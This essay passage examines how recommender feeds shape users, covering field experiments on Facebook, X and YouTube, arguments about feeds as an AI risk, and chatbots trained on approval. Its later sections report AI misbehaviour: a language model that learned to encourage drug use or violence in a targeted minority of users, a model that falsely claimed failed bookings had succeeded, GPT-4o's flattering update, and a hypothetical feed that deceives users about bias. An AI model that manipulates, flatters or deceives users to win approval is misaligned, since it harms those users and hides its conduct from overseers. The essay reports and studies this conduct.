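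Ordinary users respond to rewards too, even when they aren't trying to build an audience. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who got more likes and retweets for expressing moral outrage tended to express more of it later. Experiments on a simulated social network suggested that the feedback was a cause. A ranker adds to this effect by showing outraged posts to more people, who can then reward them. If people with extreme views give out more of the likes, as Germano and colleagues assume, they also have more influence on what other users learn to post.

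Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue similarly in *From likes to trusts* that misinformation spreads because users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts win approval, even when they are inaccurate. They also find that rewarding people for accuracy reduces misinformation while keeping them engaged. What users learn to share therefore depends on what the platform rewards, and it need not be outrage.

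A chronological feed would still give people some reason to post low-quality news, though without the extra reach that a ranking algorithm can provide. In a study of several platforms, users' lower-quality news posts got more engagement on average than the same users' higher-quality ones, including on platforms where no algorithm ranked posts. Allen, one of the researchers, told NYU Stern that the patterns suggest "human tendencies, not just technical ones". Higher-quality news was still much more common and got far more engagement in total.

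Creators can also adapt in ways that benefit viewers, as they did in Google's exploration experiment by making more successful videos.

### Users who train their own feeds

Some people choose their clicks with the algorithm in mind. A Facebook user might skip an interesting post for fear of being shown more like it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this strategising, and cites a lab experiment in which over half of users did it consciously. Other studies have found TikTok users changing how they scroll after learning that the app uses their scrolling to choose videos.

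Cen and colleagues model the interaction between a user and a platform as a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm, then recommends items and updates its beliefs about the user after each response. A naive user reacts to each item on its merits, while a strategic user chooses reactions for their effect on later recommendations, aiming for the best feed in the long run.

Users who act strategically can help the platform when both want roughly the same thing, because their behavior gives the algorithm information it would otherwise lack. For example, someone who wants more cooking videos might watch a whole one even if they find it a bit slow.

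Click data collected under one ranker can mislead a platform that uses it to evaluate another. Suppose a user enjoys occasional celebrity gossip and would naturally click on 30% of it, but clicks on only 5% because the current ranker floods anyone who shows an interest. A model trained on these clicks predicts 5%, which is correct as long as the ranker stays the same. If engineers then design a ranker that never shows more than one gossip post a day, the user could click on 30% without being flooded. The model would still predict 5%, so it would underestimate how well the new ranker would perform.

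YouTube's importance weights wouldn't fix this, because here the user's reaction to an item depends on which recommender chose it. Cen and colleagues show that when users are strategic, giving the platform a richer set of user models can leave it worse off, even though a richer set normally improves its predictions.

Platforms can look for signals that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post. Once users find out, they start controlling their pauses too. Waiting longer before updating the model is unlikely to help either, because users who care about their long-run feed don't much mind when their clicks take effect. Cen and colleagues think it is better to design an algorithm that gives users no reason to strategise, and suggest letting users choose between algorithms and give feedback directly.

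Cen and colleagues assume in their analysis that users know exactly how the algorithm works, but expect the problems to be worse in practice because real users have to guess. Someone who wrongly believes that pausing on an advert brings more adverts will scroll past products they might have bought, and the platform will record a lack of interest.

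## What have experiments on real users found?

Platforms constantly test their feeds on users, but mostly to see which version people use more. A few academic experiments have measured how a different ranking affects people's politics. Their most common measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other side, each rated from 0 to 100. In the United States this gap grew from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, a rise of 1.1 standard deviations (SD), mostly because people came to dislike the other party more. The effects below can be compared with the average yearly rise, which was just over half a point, or a little under 0.03 SD.

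### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram with Meta, which owns both platforms, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They randomly assigned US users who had agreed to take part either to a feed that put the newest posts first or to the usual ranking.

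People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

Users' politics did not detectably change. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was under 0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 SD around the estimate. The researchers also found no significant effect on users' positions on issues, their ability to tell true news from false, or whether they said they had voted.

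These estimates are precise, but they measure the effect of a fairly modest change. People answered the polarisation questions partway through, after about six weeks on average, and an effect of 0.03 SD in six weeks would match a year of the national trend. Political posts also made up only about 14% of what people with the usual feed saw on Facebook, and 5% on Instagram.

Two related experiments made narrower changes to the Facebook feed. For three months, people in one experiment saw about a third less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this change also reduced uncivil content and content from sources that repeatedly post misinformation. The other experiment removed reshared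 posts. Affective polarisation again moved by less than 0.03 SD in both, though removing reshares lowered news knowledge by 0.07 SD.

### The emergency measures

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but Meta made 63 temporary changes to that ranking during the experiment. These "break glass" measures were meant to make content from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, and the paper didn't report them. Five social scientists objected in a letter to *Science* in September 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* recounts. The letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, presents evidence that the measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed.

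Suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of the ranked feed, the emergency measures cut this to 2%, and a chronological feed contains 3%. An experiment run during the emergency would show that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to such sources, while the same experiment a few months earlier would show that it increases their exposure.

This is a serious problem for any general claim about what Facebook's algorithm shows people. It matters less for the result on attitudes, which would change only if the posts Meta suppressed were the ones that polarise people, and nobody has shown that they were. But Facebook had also reduced its boost for some political posts that spring, so the experiment tested a feed that Meta had already toned down twice.

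### Switching X's algorithm on

Nearly everyone in a study like Meta's starts out with the algorithmic feed, so the experiment can only test the effect of removing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. They could do this because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one in 2023, and about a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological feed.

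The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They used the polling company YouGov to randomly assign active US users to one feed or the other, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. The analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it. About 85% said they mostly had, and browser extension data from a smaller group showed 89% compliance.

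The table gives effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political measures mean a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (95% interval) | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
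| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No effect in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on also made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably (95% interval 1.8 to 13.0).

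The test of switching the algorithm off was large enough to detect a reversal of the effect of switching it on. It included 3,759 people who began on the algorithm, while the test of switching on included 1,206 who began on the chronological feed. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, inferred from the published P value.

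The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Still, the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

For several hundred participants, the browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm therefore favoured conservative posts, although both feeds contained about twice as many liberal ones.

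Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. After switching to the algorithm, people followed more conservative activists (0.18 SD, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had not switched (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). Turning the algorithm off doesn't make anyone unfollow an account, so people who had used it for years still followed many of the accounts it had led them to.

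The posts someone sees in X's chronological feed depend on which algorithm they used before. The theory of retraining described earlier assumes instead that a model produces the same data each time a company deploys it.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from everyone else, for instance in how much they want to control what they see, and react differently to the same posts. In this sample they were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. When the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, the results stayed about the same, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. The algorithmic feed was also X's default, so many of the chronological users had presumably used it before and were returning to it in the experiment.

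If the explanation is right, it could also account for Meta's null result, since removing Facebook's algorithm after years of use would not undo its influence on people's friends, pages and groups. Experiments that remove the whole platform should then have larger effects, because they take away the followed accounts too. The evidence for this is patchy. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018, an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD. But half of that drop came from a question about how often people had seen news that explained their own party's view, which people would see less of after leaving Facebook. The two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) tested deactivation again in 2020. Leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes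 for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results come from one platform under one owner. The results also date from 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A platform's algorithm changes many things at once, so an experiment that switches it on or off can't easily show which of them mattered. Browser extensions let researchers change just one thing, without the platform's permission. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, an extension reads the feed when it arrives on the user's computer, finds the posts relevant to the experiment, and alters them before the page appears. It can move a post, rewrite it or change the number of likes shown.

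Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored posts in real time for eight kinds of content that express hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Without removing any posts, the extension moved such content up for some randomly chosen participants and down for others, and left the feeds of comparison groups unchanged.

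Northeastern University reported that people who saw less of this content felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. Little more than a week of reranking therefore shifted feelings by roughly as much as the national trend does in three years. The shift is about 0.09 SD on the scale used above, three times the largest effect consistent with the results of Meta's experiments.

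The two results are compatible. The chronological feed in Meta's experiment reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, and these changes could push people's feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post. Their ten-day experiment was too short to tell whether the effect would grow over a year or wear off as people got used to their feed. It also didn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

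It does provide evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel and not just reveal it, which is one of the points that needed support in the earlier discussion of user tampering.

### The August 2026 reports about "ragebait"

News outlets reported in August 2026 that X's algorithm feeds people posts that enrage them. They were covering the study of 715 users by Epstein and colleagues described earlier, which found that X tended to amplify values people held less strongly. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the study was observational, but readers could easily mistake it for an experiment. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, wrote in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that the researchers "randomly selected" the users. That refers to how they recruited participants, and nobody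 received a different feed.

The mismatch is well established for this sample (correlation −0.15, 95% interval −0.17 to −0.13). The suggested explanation, that X counts angry replies as interest, has much weaker support because replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions the researchers recorded. If that share holds for the 961 reactions whose values they could label, the evidence about replies comes from about 65 reactions.

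Stanford HAI's article says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper does. In the study, likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41.

According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the company had since cut recommendations of anger-inciting content by an order of magnitude. The study's data come from September and October 2024, so recommendations may have changed a lot since then, but the report gives no measurements. X could easily test the mechanism by removing the weight on predicted replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

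### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Much of the public worry about recommenders began with the idea that YouTube leads people step by step towards extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations.

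The first three experiments each had about 2,500 participants and covered gun control or the minimum wage. Everyone began with an assigned video, then chose each later video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A random half got a balanced system, in which two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, three of the four did. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately afterwards.

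Under the slanted system, liberals' viewing choices were 6 percentage points more liberal than under the balanced one, and conservatives' were 12 points more conservative. The slanted system also changed how long some moderates stayed, with one group staying 7.3 minutes longer and another 4.9 minutes less.

Attitudes mostly did not change. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04. They found significant effects only in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose seed was conservative, both in the direction of the slant. An effect of 0.04, the upper end of the confidence interval for conservatives in the gun control experiment, would mean about one person in six moving one step on each of the five questions.

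The slanted recommendations didn't change the mix of videos people watched very much. People made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and half of one video per person. The seeds gave people a whole video from one side or the other and also influenced what followed. They did change moderates' attitudes, by up to two or three times the smallest detectable effect, so the videos could evidently persuade people.

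In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed about equally extreme or became more extreme. This tested the "rabbit hole" more directly but less realistically, since participants didn't choose what to watch. It didn't produce the feared shift in attitudes either. The researchers built the sequences by hand because they couldn't find the escalating pattern in the real recommendations they collected, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

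Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Haroon and others on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

All of these data come from after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm in response to criticism, and no experiment can now test the older version. The studies also report averages. If slanted recommendations moved one person in a hundred by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would shift by 0.01 SD, which is too small for any experiment in this section to detect.

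### What randomising individuals leaves out

In experiments like these, both groups read from the same pool of posts, and participants' friends keep their usual feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues' study therefore can't measure what economists call general equilibrium effects, which appear only once everyone's ranking changes.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a change in ranking raises a person's hostility directly by $a$. Suppose also that people pick up a fraction $b$ of the average hostility around them, $\bar{h}$. If only a few people get the new ranking, $\bar{h}$ barely moves, and an experiment measures $a$. If everyone gets it, the average has to satisfy

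$$\bar{h} = a + b\,\bar{h} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{h} = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.03$ SD, the effect on society is 0.03 SD if people don't influence each other, 0.06 SD if $b$ is 0.5, and 0.3 SD if $b$ is 0.9. The experiment has the same result in all three cases. The calculation also leaves out writers who change what they post to suit the new ranking, as the newspapers in Shen's study did.

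None of this is evidence that the effect on society is large, and other evidence suggests that feeds are not the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for about two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many countries with the same platforms have seen no similar rise.

The trained model also stays almost fixed during the experiments. X's ranker learned from hundreds of millions of people, and only a few thousand took part in the experiments, so their changed behaviour barely affected its parameters. The experiments therefore include control feedback but hardly any behavioural feedback.

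To capture the missing effects, a platform would have to randomise whole communities, with a separate model for each version of the feed. Towns could work for local news, or countries that share few accounts. This costs a great deal of precision, because people in one community resemble each other. With $m$ people per community and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of

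$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes roughly 18,000 people per group when researchers randomise individuals. If they instead randomise towns of 1,000 people, and the correlation within towns is just 0.02, they need about 21 times as many, or around 370,000 people in some 370 towns per group. A large platform could easily run an experiment of that size, but academics with a browser extension could not.

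### Testing whether a feed has learned to shift people

Even a perfect estimate of how ranking changes people wouldn't show that a system had learned to change them. X's algorithm made some users more conservative and also made them use X more. Those effects are consistent with user tampering, but also with a ranker that only predicts the next reaction. The posts the algorithm favoured had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and such a ranker would favour them whether or not they changed anyone's mind. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the shift in opinion raised engagement. In the studies by Piccardi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the researchers chose the ranking themselves, so no system had learned it.

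The test described earlier would come closer. It would randomly assign people to a myopic or far-sighted ranker for months, then put everyone on the same feed. The experiments on X suggest two improvements.

If the shared feed at the end draws on the accounts people follow, the two groups will go on seeing different posts, as Gauthier and colleagues' participants did. The feed should therefore ignore any account that someone followed during the experiment. Researchers should ask about people's views outside the app as well as counting clicks.

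The other is a third ranker. A far-sighted ranker might change people for ordinary reasons, such as offering more variety to keep them from getting bored. To separate this from a gain through changed tastes, engineers could train a second far-sighted ranker on the same logs and apply the fix described earlier, rewarding it only with the clicks that each user's original preferences predict. The results would then distinguish between three possibilities:

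| Which rankers shift people more than the myopic one does | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neither far-sighted ranker | Any shift is a side effect of ranking by the next reaction |
| Both, to a similar degree | Planning ahead shifts people, but not because the changed tastes bring in more clicks |
| Only the one rewarded with actual clicks | The system has learned to gain by changing people |

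The model of original preferences would have errors, which might make the two far-sighted rankers behave differently. Engineers could estimate the size of this effect by training both rankers on simulated users whose tastes never change, because the two should otherwise behave alike on those users.

The harder objection is ethical, because the experiment would deliberately give a system an incentive to change people to see whether it did. Participants must consent, but those who know the purpose may watch themselves more closely than usual. A platform could begin with preferences that matter less than politics, such as music or cooking, where the training methods would be the same and a lasting change would do little harm.

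## How far does the newsfeed support fears of large-scale harm from AI?

No platform is known to have run that test, but people have cited the newsfeed as a warning about AI for about a decade. They fear that a simple program with a slightly wrong objective could change billions of people to suit that objective, without anyone intending it, and that a more capable program would do so more effectively.

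### The argument in steps

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) gave an early version of this concern in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They describe a feed as an RL agent whose state includes an estimate of the user's state of mind, and whose reward is profit or a stand-in such as time spent. Such agents often find strategies that their designers never considered. One that learned to play an Atari boxing game won by trapping its opponent in a corner. Albanie and colleagues suggest that a feed could find weaknesses in people in the same way.

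A bar owner who wants to sell more drinks can ask customers to buy another, put up adverts showing people enjoying theirs, or hand out free salty snacks that make everyone thirsty. Few customers will realise why the snacks are free. Similarly, a feed that earns money from energy drinks could advertise them to a tired student the night before an exam. If it optimised for revenue over a longer period, it might learn to make the student tired by showing them posts that ruin their sleep.

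Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that feed algorithms aren't particularly intelligent but directly influence billions of people. They are usually designed to maximise clicks, and they can get more from people whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithms learn to change people's preferences.

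The reasoning behind both versions goes roughly like this:

1. A company trains a feed to increase something measurable, such as clicks, which only partly reflects what users want.
2. Users' clicks depend on what they want and believe.
3. What the feed shows them can change what they want and believe.
4. Some of those changes lead to more clicks.
5. Trial and error on billions of people finds some of these changes, even if the program has no concept of a person.
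6. A more capable program finds more effective changes, and finds them sooner.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the ten-day reranking experiment on X supports the third. The fourth is less certain than Russell suggests. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worthless to a feed designed to maximize clicks, so the step holds only if extreme users also click more. That may be true of politics, as the sharing data cited by Germano and colleagues suggest, but it needn't be true of cooking. Nobody has tested the fifth step on a deployed feed.

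AI safety researchers have also discussed a hypothetical feed that learns to mislead people about bias without representing bias, honesty or people. A company accused of bias rewards its feed whenever a user labels a story "unbiased". Suppose users give that label to 60% of slightly slanted stories, so a page of 20 gets 12 labels. If the feed replaces one story with something outrageously biased, the other 19 look fairer by comparison. If users now call 80% of those unbiased, the page gets about 15 labels, so the feed learns to include outrageously biased stories.

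This example bears on an older dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a weak AI would be bad at faking good values, so people would catch it early. The hypothetical feed misleads people from the start and gets better at it, so it never goes through a stage of clumsy lying. This only happens if the feed is rewarded for the labels its own choices produce. A classifier trained once on a fixed set of labelled stories would have no incentive to plant an outrageous one.

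Some people conclude that feeds already change people in ways that suit the feeds' objectives. Others think feeds could do this if they optimized over longer periods and had better models of their users, and others think the problem matters mainly for other AI systems.

### Do feeds already do this?

The best argument that the newsfeed supports fears of large-scale harm from AI combines results from several platforms. Switching on X's algorithm changed some users' opinions and increased their use of X. On a Chinese short-video platform, one boosted video led to weeks of extra use. Companies keep whichever version of a feed performs best over weeks, so they could be selecting for effects like these without knowing it.

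Albanie and colleagues add an example from the 2016 US presidential election. Some companies discovered by trial and error that carefully targeted fake political stories got a lot of clicks, so they produced as many of these stories as they could. Albanie and colleagues argue that even a fairly simple algorithm could have found the same strategy.

But people found that one, and the stories may have worked by appealing to what readers already believed. Researchers have found influence in one feed and delayed rewards in another, but they have not shown a feed using influence to get delayed rewards.

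Popular accounts sometimes claim more than the evidence shows. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, wrote that a Berkeley-led study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences. The study, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, used simulated users in a setting chosen so that the recommender would benefit from changing their preferences. Russell went further, listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of maximising clicks. That claim is very hard to reconcile with the modest effects found in experiments.

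### Could feeds do it with longer horizons?

The claim that newsfeeds could learn to change their users is easier to defend. In simulations, recommenders trained with standard methods learned to do this when it increased their reward, and companies have commercial reasons to make their feeds optimize for longer-term results.

Suppose a feed loses five clicks at the start by giving a user a new interest, then gains half a click a day from that interest. Over 90 days, it gains 45 clicks, for a net gain of 40.

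A difference of half a click a day is small compared with the variation between people, but a large platform could detect it. If daily clicks vary between people with a standard deviation of 30, a company needs about 58,000 users per group to detect the difference reliably from a single day's data, and a large platform has thousands of times that many. A sceptic could still object that a feed can gain more by finding posts people already like.

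Finding the strategy is much harder. Suppose the strategy takes ten recommendations, each twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one. The importance weight for the whole sequence is then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, but YouTube capped its weights at about 20. For 30 such recommendations, the weight is over a billion. Old logs therefore contain almost no usable evidence about long plans that differ much from what the feed already does.

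More capable AI could weaken this obstacle. A system that had learned a lot about people from their writing might predict how someone would respond to a month of posts without first testing those posts on anyone. Also, as feeds get better at matching existing tastes, there will be less to gain from improving the match, which would make changing those tastes relatively more attractive. So the claim about future feeds is plausible, though it depends on companies choosing to build them that way.

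### Are feeds an existential risk?

In the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, the technology critic Tristan Harris called social media algorithms an existential threat. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, debated this in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (2020). They used Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

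One contributor gave four reasons to worry about feeds more than about most AI:

- Very few organisations can invest in such algorithms on Facebook's scale, so the greatest capabilities will be concentrated.
- The system can show any post to any of about three billion people, which gives it an enormous range of actions.
- The company has an incentive to maximise time spent over a long period.
- Early failures, including attempts at deception, may be very hard to detect, especially if the company isn't looking for them.

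The contributor concluded that people would be less likely to see an alarming small failure before a catastrophic one.

A newsfeed has a vast range of possible actions: even for one user, there are about $10^{27}$ ways to fill ten places from 500 candidate posts. But many rankers never search through these, because they score posts one at a time. There is also an incentive to plan far ahead, but few deployed feeds are known to plan beyond a few hours or days.

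Concentrated control of the feed lets a handful of people change what billions see, which is dangerous if they choose badly but also lets them correct the system. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations. Meta had deliberately pushed news down the feed, and news became less visible. A company that can do this to an entire category of content still controls its ranking.

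Facebook was warned about the effects of its 2018 change within a year but took until 2020 to start cutting the boost for political posts, so detection was not the main problem. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to the company in autumn 2018, citing a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". According to Hagey and Horwitz, it got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. The effects would be much harder to notice if a feed changed each person slightly and in a different way.

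Competition and the freedom to leave also partly limit the damage. If a feed makes people miserable enough, some will quit, and a rival can offer them something better. But a rival can also win users by being more compulsive, and people who leave lose contact with friends who stay. If a feed changed someone's preferences, it might also remove their wish to leave.

Feeds alone would meet Bostrom's definition only if their effects were both drastic and permanent. Experiments have mostly found average shifts of around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and nothing suggests that society couldn't recover from them. One contributor to the debate imagined a slower route, in which algorithms gradually change people's preferences until they freely choose lives that people today would consider diminished. Short experiments can't rule this out, but they give little reason to expect it.

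A more modest argument is that feeds are a risk factor, meaning they make other catastrophes more likely. Another contributor suggested that a feed full of political scandals during a deadly pandemic could distract people from fighting the disease. *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?* calls recommenders an "existential risk amplifier" because they may weaken democracies and spread mistrust. It cites a 2017 YouTube estimate that recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours people watched.

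Even a small increase in risk can matter. If feeds raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.05%, removing that increase would be worth a lot of effort. But nobody has measured how much feeds affect the risk. The share of viewing that comes from recommendations measures their reach but not their effect, because people might have watched something just as bad, or just as good, without them. Sceptics in the 2020 debate also cited research suggesting that fake news and echo chambers were less of a problem than many people thought.

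### Feeds as an illustration and a test bed

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argue that making feeds serve users better would help with the larger problem of making advanced AI do what people want. Feeds already have billions of users who can give feedback, including on complicated goals such as getting fit or seeing friends more. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to exploit feeds, which tests their robustness better than any internal team could. Researchers could therefore quickly learn which ideas work.

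Vendrov and Nixon originally stated as fact in their essay that recommenders were extremely addictive and had side effects such as damaged relationships and political radicalisation. After the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah challenged this in a comment, they added a correction on 18 October 2021. They described the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders as "quite weak and speculative", and added that their main argument doesn't strongly depend on that evidence.

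That seems right for the test-bed argument, but their estimate of the direct harm is shakier. They calculated that people spend a combined total of about 100 million years on recommender-driven services each year, and assumed, without measuring it, that better recommenders would make this time 1% better. That would be worth a million years of healthy life annually, but Vendrov admitted to having very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

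Vendrov and Nixon's case for spillovers also has problems. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that plan in situations they have never encountered, which most recommenders don't do. They themselves warn that success with feeds could create false confidence in methods that fail on more capable systems.

The newsfeed is still a good illustration of a failure to specify an objective. YouTube went from clicks to watch time to surveys, and Facebook rewarded comments in the hope of bringing friends together. Each company chose a measure that looked reasonable and found that raising it also produced things it didn't want. This failure is well documented, and it would be a failure even if the feed had manipulated no one.

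Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes Russell's proposed remedy, a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. The newsfeed shows one difficulty with this, because it influences the behaviour it would learn from. Still, a newsfeed that treated clicks as uncertain evidence of what users want would have less reason to pursue clicks than one that treated them as the goal.

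Newsfeeds provide no evidence about the AI systems behind the worst fears, which would resist correction or make a first serious mistake that was impossible to undo. Facebook could lower a ranking weight once it saw the results, and its ranker did nothing to prevent this.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A recommender chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes its replies for one reader and so has many more ways to please them. Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The main danger is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a tendency to endorse a false belief signaled in the user's prompt.

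In the standard version of RLHF, the chatbot is penalised for moving too far from the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model flatters the user 10% of the time and is honest otherwise, and raters prefer the flattering reply in 73% of comparisons. In the usual model of such choices, that is a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained chatbot flatters 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 86% of the time. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into nearly constant flattery.

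In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded.

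In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would be easy to miss in ordinary metrics. If those users' approval rose from 40% to 90%, average approval would rise by just one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement.

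The safeguards the researchers tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the behaviour. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Most of this behavior differs from user tampering because the therapy-style conversations lasted a single turn and the model exploited weaknesses that users already had. The results also show that a short horizon offers little protection when immediate approval is easy to game. Longer horizons of up to ten steps didn't significantly increase the harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They tested only simulated users, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would respond the same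 way.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

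Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it had done well on most automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the launch the wrong decision. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

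The flattery by OpenAI's model is closer to the feared failure than anything known about a newsfeed, though OpenAI changed several things at once and could not attribute this to user ratings alone. Human oversight worked within days because the flattery was obvious to so many people. Misbehavior toward only 2% of users would not be so obvious.

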